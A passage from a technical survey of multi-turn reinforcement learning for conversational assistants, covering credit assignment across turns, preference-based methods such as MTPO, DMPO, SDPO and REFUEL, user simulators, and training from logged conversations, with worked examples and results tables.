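In the twenty-turn concession example, the first reply has an advantage of zero, but uniform credit gives it +0.1 in the nine conversations out of ten that end safely and −0.9 in the tenth. These credits average to zero, but after 100 conversations the estimate is typically still off by about 0.03. That error is larger than the advantage of each small concession at turns 7 to 14, which is −0.025. Only a quarter of conversations reach the first of those concessions.

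When rewards arrive during the conversation, a developer can reduce noise by crediting each turn only with the rewards that come after it, since a reply can't affect earlier rewards. Suppose a user asks three unrelated questions, and the assistant has an even chance of earning one point on each. The total reward has a variance of 0.75, of which the third answer contributes only 0.25. Crediting the third reply with the total would triple the noise without changing the average update. The rule doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every turn.

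### Learning from preferences between conversations

Shani and colleagues were the first to fully formulate this kind of training for conversations. A judge sees two finished conversations that started from the same context and picks the better one, and nobody labels the individual turns.

The usual preference formula assumes that every conversation has a score, so a judge who usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. But real preferences can be circular, with C preferred to A. Shani and colleagues therefore look for a policy whose conversations win at least half the time against those of any other policy, rather than the policy with the highest score. Two players who both use such a policy are in a *Nash equilibrium*, the game theory term for a situation where neither player could do better by changing strategy.

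Their Q-value for single replies, introduced earlier, uses the same preferences. Let $c$ be the finished conversation and $c'$ one that a rival policy $\pi'$ conducts from the beginning. Leaving out a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the definition is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(c \text{ preferred to } c') \mid h_t, y_t\bigr],$$

where the present policy $\pi$ continues the conversation after $y_t$.

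Suppose that in the ask-or-guess example the judge always prefers a success to a failure and tosses a coin when the results are the same. The rival is a copy of the assistant, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A successful conversation then wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and a failed one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The Q-values of the two opening replies are

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6, \qquad Q(\text{guess}) = 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4.$$

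Preferences between finished conversations are therefore enough to show that asking is better, without anyone judging the question itself.

The algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), has the policy compete against itself and then updates it at every history. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ updates and $\mu$ is the reference policy, the next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid h) \propto \mu(y \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_k(y \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q_k(h, y)}.$$

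Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the old one and to the reference, and the last makes replies with higher Q-values more probable. If the assistant starts at the reference policy and $\eta$ is 1, one update raises the probability of asking from 0.50 to 0.55 and the probability of using the answer from 0.75 to 0.82.

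Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the Nash equilibrium of the preference game with the penalty included. Their upper limit on the distance to the equilibrium roughly halves each time the number of updates doubles, and it is looser for longer conversations and for a weaker pull towards the reference. The proof assumes exact Q-values for every reply to every history, which nobody can calculate for ordinary language. In their experiments, they instead trained a critic to estimate each turn's value, and they left out one of the terms that stabilise the update. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model trained this way will reach the equilibrium.

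### The Education Dialogue experiment

To test MTPO, the researchers created an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the First World War to a student. The teacher doesn't know in advance how the student prefers to learn, for example through hands-on activities, and the student may become anxious or rude if taught another way. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, which last roughly 10 to 15 turns. The researchers then trained two smaller models to imitate the teacher and the student.

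Gemini also supplied the preferences. For the multi-turn methods, it compared whole conversations using a description of good teaching, which included clear explanations and a student who feels free to ask questions. One of these methods was MTPO-τ, a variant whose opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. Another was multi-turn RLHF, which fits an ordinary reward model to the same preferences and trains the teacher to maximise its score.

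For comparison, the researchers trained teachers on preferences between two replies to the same history. In one version, Gemini predicted which reply would lead to a better interaction, so these labels are forecasts. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation after each reply and had the AI judge compare the results.

Gemini then compared 1,000 conversations from each pair of methods, with teachers of two sizes, T5-Large (770 million parameters) and T5-XL (3 billion). "Single-turn RLHF" here means the version with forecast labels, and the percentages are win rates for the first method named.

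| Comparison | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against imitation alone | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against imitation alone | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO-τ against imitation alone | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

One of the paper's T5-XL results contains a small error. The reported win rates are 95.1 per cent for MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF and 6.9 per cent for single-turn RLHF against MTPO-τ, which add up to 102 per cent. MTPO-τ wins by a wide margin whichever figure is right.

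Comparing multi-turn with single-turn RLHF is the best test of the labels, because both methods fit a reward model to preferences. With the smaller teacher, judging whole conversations helped only slightly, and most of MTPO-τ's lead came from its different way of using the preferences. With the larger teacher, whole-conversation labels were much better, but two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

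In a separate test with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, continuing the conversations before comparing them worked no better than asking the judge for a forecast. RLHF trained on labels from the continued conversations won 48.5 per cent of the time against RLHF trained on forecasts. MTPO-τ beat both, winning 63.4 and 64.6 per cent of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that an estimate of a reply's value becomes inaccurate once training changes the policy that continues the conversation. They also point out that these labels come only from comparing replies on the same conversational path.

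No human labelled any of these conversations. Gemini wrote the original dialogues, supplied the training preferences and judged the final results, so the experiment measures how well each method matches Gemini's preferences. The researchers say they intended this, and they call the work a proof of concept. In a second environment, the car dealer, they could check results against a known reward. A dealer trained with MTPO on preferences scored 57.1 on sale price, close to the 58.4 of a dealer trained on the price itself.

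Several later methods still train for the whole conversation but no longer rely on a single final judgement. *EIBench* uses a reward for every turn, and *MICA* combines the rewards from a given turn onwards with a comparison of immediate rewards. *MICA* avoids exact comparisons between replies to the same history because the number of continuations would grow exponentially with the length of the dialogue. REFUEL, by Gao and colleagues, makes such comparisons feasible by sampling them at one turn per conversation.

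### How people judge turns and conversations

Even before assistants like ChatGPT, researchers were unsure whether people should rate each turn or the whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested both on BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook. Crowdworkers exchanged six messages each way with a bot. Depending on the method, they chose between two replies at every turn, rated every reply, chose between two whole conversations, or gave a rating from 1 to 5 at the end.

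The researchers compared the main version of BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, with three alternatives. One wrote shorter replies, one was a much smaller model, and one had no training on dialogue data. They expected the main version to be better, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. The table gives the main version's win rates when workers judged which bot they would prefer to talk to. The researchers calculated the win rates in the last two columns from the ratings.

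| Alternative | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Rating of each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best throughout. Choosing turn by turn worked very well in comparisons with the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Judging whole conversations seemed to help more when the differences were subtle. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging a turn, because the workers who chose between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who chose between conversations were reading other people's.

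The results also depended on how the researchers combined the turn-by-turn choices. Against the model without dialogue training, the main version won 80 per cent of all turns. Its win rate rose to 93 per cent when they dropped the first turn and counted which model won more of the remaining turns in each conversation. First turns were poor evidence because they were mostly greetings. The main version did badly against the smaller model on first turns, perhaps because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

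Smith and colleagues also found that a worker's ratings of later replies generally predicted the rating at the end of the conversation more strongly than ratings of earlier replies did. If people judging assistants also give more weight to recent turns, the helpful reply about the roller and tray could raise the rating of the paint conversation even though the user left with too little paint. The study had only about 70 final ratings for each model, and they varied more over time than the other measures.

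*InterMT* has much more human data, with 32,459 sets of judgements from thirty full-time annotators, covering both single turns and whole conversations. However, AI agents with image tools wrote the conversations, starting from 15,604 questions, so the labels show how people judge such conversations but not how people behave in them.

In the annotations, AI judges agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. In another test, six models from 2024 and 2025 scored conversations on the same criteria as the annotators. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at an average of 0.24 for single turns and 0.15 for whole conversations, and the other five models showed the same pattern. When the models only had to choose the better of two options, their average accuracy was between 50 and 55 per cent for both turns and conversations,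 little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason for caution about experiments like Education Dialogue, in which an AI supplies every preference.

The researchers also trained their own judge models on the human labels. Those trained on judgements of single turns predicted people's preferences better than those trained on judgements of whole conversations. This is consistent with the Education Dialogue results, because a label can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to how a conversation will turn out. The annotators noticed this in conversations that drifted from what the user wanted and left out important steps, even though every reply scored well.

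Each kind of label also helped to predict the other, and training on judgements of whole conversations to predict judgements of turns worked better than the reverse. The researchers think this is because people's overall preferences are more stable than their reactions to single replies. Judgements of whole conversations therefore contain some information about turns, though predicting whether a person will like a reply doesn't measure the reply's effect on the outcome.

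### Why reward models struggle with whole conversations

A developer who can't afford to have people read every conversation needs a reward model to score them. Many preference datasets are poorly suited to training one because the two conversations in each pair differ only in the last reply, as in Anthropic's live comparisons. Any score given to the shared history cancels out when the two are compared, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly by scoring only the last reply and never learn to penalise an assistant for contradicting itself four turns earlier.

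Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, created pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They cut an existing conversation off at a random turn and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns. In one continuation, the assistant answered normally. In the other, a hidden prompt at each turn instructed it to invent a related but different request and answer that instead. The transcript kept only the user's original message and the answer to the invented request, so this version was worse at every turn and nobody had to label the pair.

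The researchers trained one reward model on about 73,000 pairs from Skywork, a standard preference dataset, and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 new ones. Both started from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To test them, the researchers simulated three-turn conversations from 1,000 opening prompts. At each turn an assistant produced two, four or eight possible replies, and the reward model chose one. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations.

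Gemini preferred the conversations guided by the reward model trained on the additional data, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidate replies. The additional data also raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions that require reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6 to 82.5 per cent.

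This evidence is encouraging but limited. Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote the new training pairs and judged the results, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences. The researchers didn't train a third model on 31,000 extra ordinary pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the differences over several turns. The test also had the reward model choose only between replies to the same history, so it didn't measure whether the model could judge which of two different conversations was better.

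The faults in the new pairs also differ from those in the property fund conversation. When an assistant answers the wrong question at every turn, the failure is visible in any single exchange. But an assistant that gradually adopts a user's false belief answers every message directly, and each reply follows sensibly from the one before. A reward model trained on the first kind of failure may not detect the second.

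### Comparing conversations of different lengths

A developer can also train directly on pairs of whole conversations with no reward model, by extending DPO. This causes a problem that doesn't arise with single replies. DPO treats the policy itself as a source of scores. If $\mu$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving it, the score of a reply is

$$r(h, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\mu(y \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h).$$

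$Z(h)$ makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, and calculating it would mean considering every reply the model could give. DPO avoids this by comparing two replies to the same history, which have the same $Z(h)$, so it cancels. Two whole conversations pass through different histories, so their $Z(h)$ terms don't cancel.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, solve part of the problem by changing the penalty. Their method, DMPO, limits how far the policy can change the frequency of each combination of history and reply, instead of limiting its choices at each history separately. Every combination then has the same constant $Z$. But each turn still adds one $\beta \log Z$ to the total, so a preferred conversation of $T_w$ turns and a rejected one of $T_l$ turns leave a difference of

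$$(T_w - T_l)\,\beta \log Z,$$

if later turns count as much as earlier ones. Suppose that $\beta \log Z$ is 0.1, the preferred conversation has eight turns and the rejected one has twelve. The leftover term is −0.4, which on its own lowers the predicted probability of the correct preference from 50 to 40 per cent.

DMPO removes the term by dividing each conversation's total by its number of turns, or by the sum of the turns' weights when it discounts later turns. The constant then appears once on each side and cancels. But because the method now compares averages, one serious mistake in a twenty-turn conversation counts only a quarter as much as the same mistake in a five-turn conversation. This could be a disadvantage for delayed failures, which tend to happen in long conversations.

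Ma and colleagues object that the division by length has no rigorous justification, because the preference formula applies to totals. Shi and colleagues describe their method as a good approximation. They tested it on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, not on conversations with users. Developers still use it for similar work. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, uses DMPO to train agents that carry out command-line tasks, on pairs of runs in which one scored higher than the other on automatic checks.

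SDPO, Ma and colleagues' method, avoids the correction by comparing stretches of equal length. GPT-4o reads a conversation that went badly and finds a turn where the assistant made a mistake. The researchers then sample five new conversations from just before that turn and keep the best one if it improves on the original. GPT-4o picks out the part that made the new conversation better, and SDPO compares it with a stretch of the same length from the original.

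The SDPO paper compares SDPO with other methods on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played situations in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o scored, from 0 to 10, how well a model with 8 billion parameters achieved its goal. ETO, one of those other methods, trains on the same pairs of whole conversations as DMPO but doesn't correct for length.

| Training | What it compares | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
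|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | Nothing | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO | Single replies | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | Whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | Whole conversations, corrected for length | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | Stretches of equal length | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Comparing whole conversations worked better than comparing single replies, but the length correction made almost no difference. It should matter more when the conversations in a pair differ more in length. SDPO did best, though only by a small margin when the other speaker was GPT-4o. GPT-4o also found the mistakes for training and scored the results. SDPO's lead may come from leaving out irrelevant turns, or from starting both conversations just before the mistake, which gives the other speaker less opportunity to cause the difference.

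## Estimating what a turn changes in the rest of the conversation

SDPO samples new conversations from the point just before a suspected mistake. A researcher can measure the effect of any reply in a similar way, by continuing the same history with two different replies, finishing both conversations and comparing the outcomes. The alternative is to train a critic on past conversations to predict the outcome of each reply. Replaying requires a model that simulates the user convincingly. A critic can learn from real users, but it has to predict the outcomes of replies that the assistant has rarely tried.

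### Replaying a conversation from one turn

A language model can continue from the same partial transcript as often as a researcher likes, because the transcript contains all the information the model has about the conversation. Gao and colleagues call this a *reset*. Researchers can't return a real user to their state of mind before an earlier reply, but if a second model plays the user, they can restart both sides of the conversation.

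Suppose the two replies to history $h$ are $y$ and $y'$, and the finished conversations have returns $G$ and $G'$. A Q-value is the expected return after a reply, so $G$ averages $Q(h,y)$ and $G'$ averages $Q(h,y')$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[G - G' \mid h, y, y'] = Q(h, y) - Q(h, y').$$

The two conversations are identical up to the reply, so nothing earlier can explain the difference between their returns. Chance events after the reply can contribute to the difference, but the errors they introduce average to zero. The difference in returns is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values.

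One pair is weak evidence, however. In the ask-or-guess example, the true difference between asking and guessing is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, but a single pair can only give 1, 0 or −1. The variance of the difference is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.4, so after $n$ pairs the standard error (the typical size of the error) is $\sqrt{0.4/n}$. This is 0.1 after 40 pairs and 0.05 after 160. Using 40 pairs at every turn of one twenty-turn conversation would take 16,800 assistant replies and nearly as many simulated user messages.

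The two replies also have to differ in a way that affects the outcome. In the twenty-turn concession example, the assistant rarely takes back its concession at turn 7, so only about one sampled pair in ten contains both a reply that takes it back and one that strengthens it. Taking the concession back raises the chance of a safe ending from 0.575 to 1. A researcher can avoid most of the sampling by writing a reply that takes the concession back and testing it directly.

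The estimate is unbiased only for the policy, simulated user and scoring method that produced it. If the simulated user is more patient than real users, adding more pairs makes the estimate converge to a value that is wrong for real users.

### From replayed pairs to a training rule

REFUEL, the method in Gao and colleagues' paper, needs only one pair at each history, because the errors average out over many conversations during training. It starts from a common goal in reinforcement learning. The next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ should favour replies with high Q-values but stay close to the present policy $\pi_k$:

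$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Q^{\pi_k}(h,y) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid h)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

KL is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and a larger $\eta$ allows a bigger change. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid h)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(h,y)}}{Z(h)}.$$

Here $Z(h)$ has the same role as in DPO and is just as impractical to calculate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

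$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln Z(h) + \ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y \mid h)}{\pi_k(y \mid h)}\right).$$

A second reply to the same history has the same $Z(h)$, so subtracting its equation from this one removes the unknown term:

$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,y) - Q^{\pi_k}(h,y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y \mid h)}{\pi_k(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y' \mid h)}{\pi_k(y' \mid h)}\right).$$

The Q-values on the left are still unknown, but $G - G'$ is an unbiased estimate of their difference. REFUEL therefore adjusts the policy to minimise the average squared gap between the right-hand side and the observed difference:

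$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_k(y \mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_k(y' \mid h)}\right) - (G - G')\right)^{2}\right].$$

The average minimizes squared error, so with enough data the noise in individual pairs cancels out. A critic is unnecessary because the change in the policy's own probabilities represents the difference in Q-values.

In the ask-or-guess example with $\eta = 1$, an exact update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, which raises the probability of asking from 0.50 to 0.60. At the second turn the Q-values differ by 0.8, so the probability of using the user's answer rises from 0.75 to 0.87.

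The formula contains only the probabilities of the two replies at the chosen turn, although the returns depend on everything that follows. This avoids DMPO's problem with conversations of different lengths and limits the computation needed. REFUEL picks one turn at random in each conversation, finishes the conversation, then goes back to that turn and finishes the conversation again with a different reply. For a twenty-turn conversation, this requires generating about 30 assistant replies on average.

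Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If $J$ is a policy's expected return, $T$ the number of turns and $K$ the number of rounds of training, then at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) \le O\!\left(T\sqrt{1/K} + T\sqrt{C_s C_y\, \varepsilon}\right)$$

for any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often $\pi^*$ reaches particular histories and gives particular replies than the assistant in training does. If $\pi^*$ relies on a reply the assistant never tries, $C_y$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The proof also assumes that training starts from a random policy, whereas in practice it starts from a capable model.

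### Training on the assistant's own histories

Old transcripts can supply histories with little effort, but using them causes the covariate shift described earlier. If an earlier version of the assistant always held firm at turn 6 of the property fund conversation, a new version that sometimes concedes there won't be trained to object to the loan at turn 15. Yet in one in six of its own conversations, the new version reaches turn 15 without having recovered from conceding.

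The mismatch tends to grow as the conversation gets longer. Suppose a new policy makes a slip at 5 per cent of turns, and the slip never appears in the old transcripts. Then 23 per cent of its conversations contain one by turn 5 and 64 per cent by turn 20. After the first slip, the policy is continuing from a history unlike those it trained on.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in conversations of up to five turns. They trained Llama-3-8B in conversations that began with prompts requiring complex reasoning, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. A reward model scored each finished conversation. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' conversations with the original model's after each turn, using 500 test prompts.

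REFUEL extends the team's earlier single-turn method, REBEL, so versions of REBEL make the best comparison. In the table, "old histories" come from the dataset, and "own histories" come from the model being trained. The figures are percentage win rates against the original model.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only, old histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
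| Last turn only, own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, old histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, own histories (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Using the model's own histories and training at every turn instead of only the last each added about 2.5 points to the average win rate. The pattern over turns fits the explanation, since training only the last turn on old histories had the highest win rate at turn 1 but then fell below 50 per cent, while REFUEL did best from turn 3 onwards. But each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so many of the differences between individual win rates could be due to chance.

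REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model won more often at the first three turns and on average. The larger model also simulated the user in both training and testing, so REFUEL's model was tested with the same simulated user it had trained with.

In a second experiment, the researchers took the user's questions from existing datasets, so the assistant's replies couldn't change them. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, at 82.8 per cent on Anthropic's conversations and 79.6 per cent on the reasoning prompts, against 80.2 and 73.4 for the closest version of REBEL. Because the questions were fixed, some of REFUEL's benefit must come from learning to continue well from its own replies. On the reasoning prompts, another version of REBEL got a higher score from the reward model than REFUEL but won only 70.4 per cent of GPT-4's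 comparisons. Replay gives unbiased estimates of the reward model's scores, but those scores can differ from another judge's assessment of the same conversations.

### Looking only a few turns ahead

Wu and colleagues reduce the cost of replay by stopping the continuations early. When they estimate their multiturn-aware reward, they look no more than $w$ turns ahead. The score of a conversation $c$ is

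$$R(c) = R_{\text{task}}(c) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(c),\, 1] + R_{\text{judge}}(c).$$

The first term measures success at the task, the second penalises length, and the third is an AI judge's rating of qualities such as engagement. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote the code immediately, removing punctuation and common words without asking. Another first asked the user about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on correctness alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the scoring included later turns, especially two or three of them, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

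The researchers used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write code and solve maths problems with the simulated user. They compared it with the untrained model, which they instructed to ask questions when it needed to. Training with DPO on fresh conversations raised similarity to the target document from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale, the share of working programs from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. The paper's headline gain of 18.5 per cent is an average of relative improvements, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The AI judge's ratings of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 for documents, but the training had rewarded a similar judgement.

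Wu and colleagues compared windows of one, two and three turns, but only on document editing. All three worked better than scoring the reply immediately, even when the immediate score used the same three parts. Longer windows generally worked better than shorter ones, but the researchers considered two turns a good compromise between performance and cost.

Training this way also taught the model to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

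The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with an assistant, in conversations of at least eight turns. Each person got the trained model, the original model or the original with instructions to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the trained one rose. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. The results are good evidence that training a model with a simulated user can help real people. They don't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because no participant used a model trained on immediate scores.

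A three-turn look-ahead window would work badly in the twenty-turn concession example. From turn 6 it reaches only turn 9, but the user doesn't mention the loan until just before turn 15. If the score penalises only an endorsement of the loan, holding firm and half-conceding get the same score, although their Q-values differ by 0.4. The window doesn't reach turn 20 until turn 17, when the assistant is already helping with the paperwork whatever happens. The twentieth reply would then get all the blame, and the first concession would get none.

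One solution is to score agreement with the false belief as a harm in itself, if the developer knows the belief is false. The developer can also estimate the conversation's value where the window ends. After a half-concession, the assistant may recover within three turns. If it doesn't, the value at that point is 0.525. Averaging over both possibilities gives the correct Q-value of 0.6, but this requires a critic that can predict the loan's consequences before anyone has mentioned a loan.

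### How closely simulated users match real ones

Several studies from 2026 test replay's main assumption, that the simulated user reacts as a person would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of airline and retail customer service, with 451 people. The participants worked through the same 165 tasks with the same assistant, and the researchers compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models.

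The models playing customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little uncertainty, and changed direction after an error instead of complaining. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a similarity index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the assistant, the best simulator scored 76.0 when compared with people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. These people were also playing assigned customers, so the study doesn't measure how either the models or the people differ from someone whose flight was really cancelled.

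The simulators differed less from people in task outcomes than in style. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, success rates on tasks of similar difficulty differed from the human rates by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45 for communication style, compared with 87 for people.

A simulator's error matters for credit assignment mainly when it changes the estimated *difference* in success between two replies. If an overly cooperative simulated user raises the chance of success equally after both, the error cancels out. It may not cancel for clarifying questions, because a simulator that always answers patiently makes asking look better than it is. In the ask-or-guess example, replay with such a simulator would still show asking ahead by 0.4, even if real users' impatience had eliminated that lead. A simulator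 that rarely complains would also give an assistant little practice in resisting pressure.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better simulator produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one small model with different simulators and kept the reward, judges and algorithm the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT models. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent.

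Rewards during training had still been higher with the role-playing simulator, so they were a poor guide to people's preferences. Real opening messages and varied personalities made role-playing more useful, as the table shows for WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
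| Role-playing, with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Using a larger model for role-playing brought no clear gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0 per cent. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding. The training gave each conversation a single score, so the experiment measures how the simulator affects learning overall, not how it affects estimates for individual turns.

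UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on users' messages, scored only 62.0 on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, below many ordinary models. But Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator in a similar way, and it was their most useful one in training. The tasks and models differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a general similarity score may not identify the best simulator for training. CollabLLM's role-playing simulator also produced an assistant that people liked. The simulator's instructions included typical user behaviour and matching the user's earlier style, which may have made it more like the improved versions in the table.

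Other recent results suggest that the problem is hard to fix with instructions. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. Asking for short messages and showing real examples changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated users from real ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that training a 4-billion-parameter model with less capable simulated users didn't improve its results with such users on a customer-service test. The trained model's scores fell less when the user became weaker, but only because it did worse with strong users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found, as Suh and colleagues did, that a trained simulator led to higher benchmark scores than one that only followed instructions.

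### Learning from logged conversations

A developer who deploys an assistant can learn from its real users instead. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose a method called IterPO. It repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current assistant and record a batch of complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every reply, calculate the return from that turn to the end.
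3. Train a critic to predict this return from the history and the reply.
4. Use the critic as the reward model in ordinary single-turn GRPO, then deploy the new assistant.

In step 4, the assistant writes several replies to a logged history, and the critic scores each one by its predicted return, so nobody has to continue those conversations. The training code is the same as for a single reply. The histories come from the policy that the developer is about to improve, so the mismatch described earlier starts small in each round.

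A reply's Q-value is the average return after it. The critic learns this average because it is trained to minimise squared error. But almost every logged history occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from similar conversations.

The paper's main theorem explains why a one-turn method can improve whole conversations. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. If at every history

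$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}[Q^\pi(h,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(h,y)],$$

then $V^{\pi'}(h_1) \ge V^\pi(h_1)$ for every opening history. In words, if the new policy chooses better replies at every point, judged by how the *old* policy would continue, then it does at least as well over the whole conversation. The proof uses a standard result, which without discounting is

$$V^{\pi'}(h_1) - V^\pi(h_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Bigl[\sum_t A^\pi(h_t, y_t)\Bigr].$$

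The total improvement is the sum of the advantages under the old policy, averaged over the new policy's conversations. Suppose training raises the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.6 and of using the answer from 0.75 to 0.9. The first change contributes 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. At the second turn, the average advantage is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, and 60 per cent of conversations reach that turn, which adds 0.072. The chance of success should therefore rise by 0.112. Calculating it directly gives the same increase, from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.712.

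The guarantee becomes much weaker when the critic makes mistakes. If its predictions can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_Q$ and the optimiser falls short of the best policy by $\delta$ at each history, the paper's second theorem gives

$$V^{\pi'}(h_1) - V^\pi(h_1) \ge -\frac{\delta + 2\varepsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

for the version in the experiments, which has no penalty for moving away from the old policy. The right-hand side is never positive, so the theorem limits the possible damage without promising any improvement. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.9, errors of only 0.02 in the critic would allow a loss of 0.4. That is a worst case, and the actual results were usually much better.

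### Six negotiation tests

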